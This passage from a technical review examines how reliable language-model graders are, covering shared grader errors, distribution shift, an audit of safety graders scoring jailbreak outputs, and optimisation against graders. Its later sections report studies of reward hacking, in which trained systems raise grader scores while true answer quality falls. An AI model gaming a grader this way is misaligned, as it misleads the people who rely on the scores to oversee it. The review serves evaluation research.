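Agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that a particular verdict is right. All nine graders agreed on 319 items in the first set, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the graders' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. Kohli chose many items that people disagree on, so some of the verdicts counted as wrong may be defensible. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders provided only as much evidence as 2.7 independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that dependence between graders' errors matters more than the size of the panel.

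Shared errors also limit what an evaluator gains by referring doubtful cases to another grader. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) checked how three inexpensive language models graded 84 items on which JEV had made some of its most confident errors in rubric-based marking. The models repeated JEV's mistake in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Some of the reference labels may be doubtful, because human raters had disagreed on most of the items that had several raters. Referring JEV's uncertain verdicts to one of these models never improved on the best single grader by more than 2.7 points, although it often saved more than half the cost. A much stronger grader can correct more mistakes where answers are objectively right or wrong. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors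 on JudgeBench.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, look for signs that a panel's verdict is unreliable even when its members agree. Their method needs no human labels and combines three signals:

- how evenly the panel's estimated preference is divided between the two answers (U)
- how uncertain each grader is, and how far its probabilities differ from what the other graders' responses predict (C)
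- how much the graders' probabilities change when the evaluator swaps the answers or rewords the rubric (S).

Each signal becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, compared with other items from the same benchmark, and the risk score is:

risk = 1 − [(1 − U) × (1 − C) × (1 − S)]^(1/3)

One very high signal is enough to produce a high risk score. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, the whole panel chose the wrong answer, but its probabilities were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, so the risk score was 0.967.

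Averaged over five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time. In the half of items with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% of verdicts were wrong, compared with 17.4% when the half was chosen using the best of the simpler measures that Ba and colleagues tested. The method also ranked verdicts better than those measures when at least 80% of the graders agreed. But the error rate in the lower-risk half ranged from 6% on the academic test MMLU to 24% on LLMBar, a test of instruction following. Ba and colleagues warn that a verdict with a low score can still be wrong, particularly when the graders share a bias. An evaluator can use the score to decide which verdicts to check first, but still needs labelled answers to find out how often the remaining ones are wrong.

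## When the answers change or are optimised against the grader

An evaluator measures a grader's error rates on one set of outputs and then applies them to another. Corrections that use old labels, bounds and confidence thresholds all rely on this step, which can fail in three ways:

- **The base rate changes.** The new test is harder or easier, but the grader still passes the same share of correct answers and the same share of incorrect ones.
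- **The outputs are of a new kind.** They come from a different system or subject, for example, and the grader is better or worse at marking them.
- **Someone has optimised the outputs against the grader.** A developer has selected outputs, or trained a system, to get high marks, so the outputs contain more of the mistakes that the grader misses.

A changed base rate is the easiest to handle, because the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives the right score using old labels. New or optimised outputs change the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and an evaluator with only old labels can't tell by how much.

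### Outputs of a new kind

Fiedler found a case in which labels from one system reversed a comparison with another. Mistral Large graded biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. It passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma's true score was higher, at 76.6% against Qwen's 71.8%.

Suppose the evaluator has labels only for Qwen, the system already in use. On Qwen's answers the grader has a specificity of 0.395 and a J of 0.383. It passes 69.9% of Gemma's answers, so the Rogan–Gladen correction gives Gemma a score of:

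(0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / 0.383 = about 25%

Fiedler's estimate put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49), although Gemma was actually ahead. The raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, so the correction increased the error. With the same number of labels, half from each system, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points.

Part of the difference in sensitivity may come from the task. The grader assessed whether each system's reasoning, shown without the final answer, was accurate and sufficient, while the reference label depended only on the final answer. If Gemma more often reached a right answer through incomplete reasoning, the grader would have failed those responses even though the reference label counted them as correct.

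Error rates that look similar may not be similar enough. On maths questions, the difference in J between the two systems could have been due to chance, and the systems performed almost equally well. Yet reusing Qwen's labels put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6.

Confidence thresholds have the same problem. Badshah and colleagues set thresholds on one benchmark, aiming for at most 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, and used them on another. With thresholds from RewardBench, up to 20% of accepted verdicts on harder benchmarks were wrong. With thresholds from the harder benchmarks, only 3.5% to 6.7% of accepted verdicts on RewardBench were wrong, so the grader rejected more cases than it needed to. Thresholds carried over well between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are about equally hard.

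*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) proves that checking that the grader's accuracy is the same on both sets does not solve this. Suppose that half the verdicts on the old test have 95% confidence and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have 65% confidence and are right 65% of the time, so overall accuracy is 80%. If the grader is right 80% of the time at both confidence levels on the new test, its accuracy has not changed, but its confidence no longer indicates which verdicts are more likely to be right. Measuring accuracy on the new test also requires labels from that test, which the evaluator was trying to avoid.

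### An audit of safety graders

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined graders on outputs that differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once. Tests of a model's safeguards try to make it comply with harmful requests, and a grader decides whether it did. The researchers put 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open models, ranging in size from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen3-32B. They used five types of attack: asking directly, two kinds of automated search for text to add to the request, many random alterations of the request, and rewriting by another model.

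A grader called StrongREJECT picked out the outputs it considered harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. Only 1,437 outputs, or 22%, were harmful by this standard. (The paper's text attaches the 22% to the harmless outputs, but that contradicts its own counts.)

The researchers then tested four other safety graders on 2,746 of the labelled outputs, chosen so that half the outputs for each combination of model and attack were harmful. The graders' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 50% for guessing. HarmBench's own grader was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs when the researchers asked directly, and on 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

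A different cut-off would not have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless output from Llama, the grader JailJudge scored the harmful one higher only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Agreement between graders did not show that they were right, either. Three of the graders each correctly judged between 17% and 30% of the outputs that all the other graders had misjudged.

These figures describe a hard subset, because people labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. The researchers chose this design because most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labelling those would have used up their budget. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs, of which StrongREJECT flags 300. If another grader is right on 57% of those 300 and on 99% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 97.7%.

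The audit's data contain none of the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, so they can't show how many harmful outputs the graders would miss in a full test. If the graders share StrongREJECT's weaknesses, selecting its false alarms also selects outputs that they wrongly flag as harmful. Different definitions of harm may also explain some of the disagreement, because people counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the instructions it gave would not have worked. The four graders are specialised safety graders published in 2024, so the audit is weak evidence about current frontier models used as graders.

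The subset matters all the same, because flagged outputs are the ones that determine an attack's reported success rate.

### How repeated attempts collect false alarms

Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of its outputs. If the grader wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, independently each time, the probability of at least one false alarm in n harmless outputs is:

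1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 0.1% for a single attempt, 63% for 1,000 attempts and over 99.9% for 10,000. The attack that altered requests at random made up to 10,000 attempts per request. A grader that is accurate enough for single answers can therefore make such an attack appear to succeed nearly every time against a model that never complies.

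In one of the audit's comparisons, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision on its outputs. This correction is rough because an attack with several flagged outputs has several chances of including a really harmful one. If each flag independently has a 22% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 71% with five flags and 92% with ten.

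The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. But flags on the same request are unlikely to be independent, since a harmless phrase that triggers a false flag once can appear in every output. Having a person read the flagged outputs is safer, and one confirmed case is enough to show that the attack worked.

Some attacks use a grader's verdicts to guide their search. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge's figure was lowest (48%) for an attack of this kind and highest (64%) for a similar search without the feedback. This fits the idea that feedback from a grader makes outputs harder to judge, but it is one comparison with one grader and one model.

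### Selecting answers with the grader

Selection can improve a system and still make the grader's score much less accurate. Take a system that answers 40% of questions correctly and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The developer has the system answer each question again until the grader passes an answer, and delivers only that one. If all questions are equally hard and the grader always repeats its verdict on the same answer, the results are:

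| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 40% | 67% |
| Raw score | 54% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.7 | 0 |

The system really has improved, because 36 of every 54 answers that the grader passes are correct. But the grader now overstates the true score by 33 points instead of 14. This can't be corrected, because J is zero on the delivered answers, and correcting with the old error rates would give an impossible score of 117%.

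A second grader with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first grader's, passes 70% of the delivered answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 67%, the true score. The more mistakes the two graders share, the more the second one overstates the score.

### Search systems that use a grader

Clarke and Dietz report two demonstrations of this effect from TREC in 2024. The first is the run that the grader UMBRELA ranked fifth and people ranked 28th. To build it, a team pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and ordered the documents by those judgements. The team used the same model as UMBRELA but a different published prompt, so keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret would not have prevented the inflated ranking.

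The same team also used a model to reorder the results of the organisers' baseline system, which moved the system from ninth to fourth in the human ranking and from seventh to third in UMBRELA's. Building a grader into a search system can therefore genuinely improve it.

For the second demonstration, Clarke and Dietz simulated what would have happened if every team had done this. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's own grades, then scored the new rankings with both UMBRELA's grades and the human ones. Most systems improved by the human grades, but the two rankings of systems agreed less than before:

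| Systems compared | Tau as submitted | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

UMBRELA gave 12 of the reordered systems scores above 0.95, while the human grades put the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72.

The negative figure is weak evidence by itself. Five systems form ten pairs, and a tau of −0.40 means the two rankings agreed on three of them. Two random rankings would agree on three or fewer about a quarter of the time. The fall among the top 60 is more reliable, but part of it may have a harmless cause. Reordering every system's results by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and therefore harder for any grader to rank. The simulation is also an extreme case, because every system used exactly the grades that later scored it.

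*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what developers gain by knowing parts of the evaluation. Their system writes reports with citations, and a grader checks whether each report contains the facts on a human-written list and whether the citations support the text. When the system used the grader's own prompts to discard weakly supported sentences, its citation score rose by 18% to 20%. When it also had the list of facts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

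At TREC in 2025, discarding such sentences raised the citation score from 0.83 to 0.99 in a task scored by this grader. In another task, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differ, so the gap does not measure the inflation exactly. But people distinguished between the methods, while the grader gave nearly all of them the same score.

### Bias without deliberate optimisation

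A system can benefit from a grader's mistakes even if its developers never saw the grader. A language model that ranks search results puts the passages it rates as relevant at the top, including irrelevant ones it has misjudged. If the grader misjudges the same passages, it will overrate the ranking.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared language-model rankers with artificial rankings built from human relevance labels. On TREC 2019 queries, the ideal artificial ranking scored 0.89 and the best language-model ranker 0.75 when graded with the human labels. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the grader, the order reversed, and they scored 0.86 and 0.95. The experiment probably exaggerates the grader's bias towards language-model rankers, because the ideal ranking follows one set of human labels, including its mistakes, and a second group of people would also have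 scored it lower than the first group did. But this can't explain the whole reversal unless the second group would also have scored the language-model ranker considerably higher.

Balog and colleagues found no sign that the grader preferred AI-written text. They had a model rewrite the passages from 4,000 query-passage pairs, and the grades did not rise. The bias therefore seems to come from which passages a ranker selects rather than from their style.

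In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight ranking models from three families into graders. In around 40% to 50% of comparisons, these graders agreed with human assessors at least as well as UMBRELA did. But when they graded search systems built on the same eight models, each tended to give the highest scores to systems built on its own model or others from its family. The Rank1 graders agreed with people best overall, yet the human labels usually placed search systems built on Rank1 below those built on the other two families. Rank1's human scores may be too low, because people had not judged many of its results. Testing the graders on ordinary systems had not shown how they would score systems built on the same or related models.

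### Training against a grader

Developers also use graders to train systems. In reinforcement learning, the system produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the risk with a simple model:

grader's score = true quality + bias + noise

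Training can raise the score by raising either true quality or bias. In "reward hacking", bias rises while true quality stays the same or falls.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with a grader deciding which rubric criteria each answer met. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the stronger models much more often before training, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The most common grading error was crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them.

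The scores GPT-4o-mini gave the medical system kept rising until the end of training. The system's scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain on that benchmark.

A more accurate grader reduces the damage but may not prevent it if the rubric leaves out something important. When the three stronger models judged answers without the rubric, overall quality fell less than half as much after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader as it did with GPT-4o-mini. But after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger models preferred the trained system's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric and the original system's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained system's answers were longer and more complete but less accurate and relevant. No people marked these answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues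 trained only once in each setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A grader related to the one used in training may understate how much training has worsened the answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical consultations raised coverage by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its original level. A grader from the same family as the training grader measured a smaller drop.

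### When to collect new labels

A grader needs to be validated again if the systems it grades change. The grader UMBRELA succeeded in ranking the systems at TREC in 2024, but few of them contained anything like UMBRELA, so this was weak evidence that it could rank later systems that do. A grader also needs a new check when the subject or source of the answers changes. *BenGER* found that its grader followed human marks less closely on law solutions written by models than on those written by people.

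An evaluator can check whether a grader has become more lenient by giving it a small set of new answers known to be wrong. Suppose the grader used to pass 10% of incorrect answers, and the evaluator investigates if it passes ten or more out of 50 new ones. If its error rate has not changed, this happens only about 2% of the time. A check of this size can reliably detect a large decline but not a moderate one. If the grader now passes 30% of incorrect answers, the check detects the change 96% of the time, but if it passes 20%, only 56% of the time.

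If the evaluator has to label a random sample of current outputs to find those 50 incorrect answers, using all the labels with PPI++ is better than only using them to check the old error rates.

Labelling outputs from both systems in a comparison need not take more labels than evaluating one system. Fiedler's maths comparison used 430 labels, half from each system, and PPI++ gave an interval about 14 points wide that contained the true difference. Doubling the labels narrowed the interval to about eight points. If only the grader changes, no new labels are needed, because the new grader can mark the outputs people have already labelled.

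When outputs have been optimised against the grader, the labels must come from the outputs that remain after selection or training. In the example where the developer kept only answers that the grader passed, 200 labels on the delivered answers would estimate the true score of 67% to within about 6.5 points. The grader would not improve this estimate, because it passes every answer. After optimisation, the grader therefore no longer reduces the number of labels needed, which was the reason to use it.

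Whether new labels are worth their cost depends on the decision. If an expert label costs $10, labelling 200 answers from each of 20 prototypes costs $40,000. A developer could instead use a grader to choose the two most promising prototypes and spend $4,000 on labels for those. Balog and colleagues recommend a similar use of graders, to decide which systems humans should evaluate. If the grader is wrong, the developer may discard a good prototype, but the final claim is still based on human labels.

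Between rounds of labelling, a second grader that developers do not optimise against is a cheaper way to detect reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks scores from the training grader and from a stronger grader of another family. A fixed bias in either grader shifts all its scores equally, so it cannot explain why one grader's scores rise while the other's fall. Scores moving in opposite directions are therefore good evidence of reward hacking, but hacking could raise both graders' scores if they share a weakness.

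Keeping a grader apart from development makes an evaluation harder for outsiders to check, because they need the grader's prompts, verdicts and labels. Dietz and colleagues recommend sharing tests through platforms that run systems without showing developers the evaluation material. An evaluator without such a platform can publish everything after the results are final and write new questions for the next round, although developers may still learn to predict what the grader rewards.
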